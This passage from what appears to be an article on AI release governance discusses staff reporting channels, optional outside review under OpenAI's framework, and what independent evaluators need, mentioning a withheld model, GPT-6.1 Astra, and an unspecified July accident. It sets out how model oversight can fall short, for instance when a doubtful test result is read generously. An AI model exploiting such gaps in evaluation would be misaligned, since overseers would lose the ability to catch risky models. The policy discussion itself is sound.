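A resignation can alert the public, but it also removes a knowledgeable critic from the next decision. A reporting channel is of little use unless staff can use it without risking their jobs and a serious report delays the release until someone outside the product team has answered it. A company could publish how many concerns staff raised about each model and how many led to a change.

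### What outside reviewers could add

Under OpenAI's framework, the company "may" seek advice from external experts, so outside review is optional. Barez welcomed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also worried that companies could shape the rules for their own benefit. OpenAI has called for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before release and support independent assessments.

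An outside reviewer doesn't lose revenue when a launch is delayed. More importantly, the reviewer could examine the models a company releases as well as those it withholds. The public knows that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, but the greater danger may be a model that narrowly passed because someone interpreted a doubtful result generously.

How much she adds depends on how and when she tests the model. If she only repeats the developer's tests, she will miss most of what the developer missed. She needs her own tests and access to records of internal incidents. She also needs to start before the company uses the model internally, because a review just before launch would come too late to prevent an accident like the one in July.
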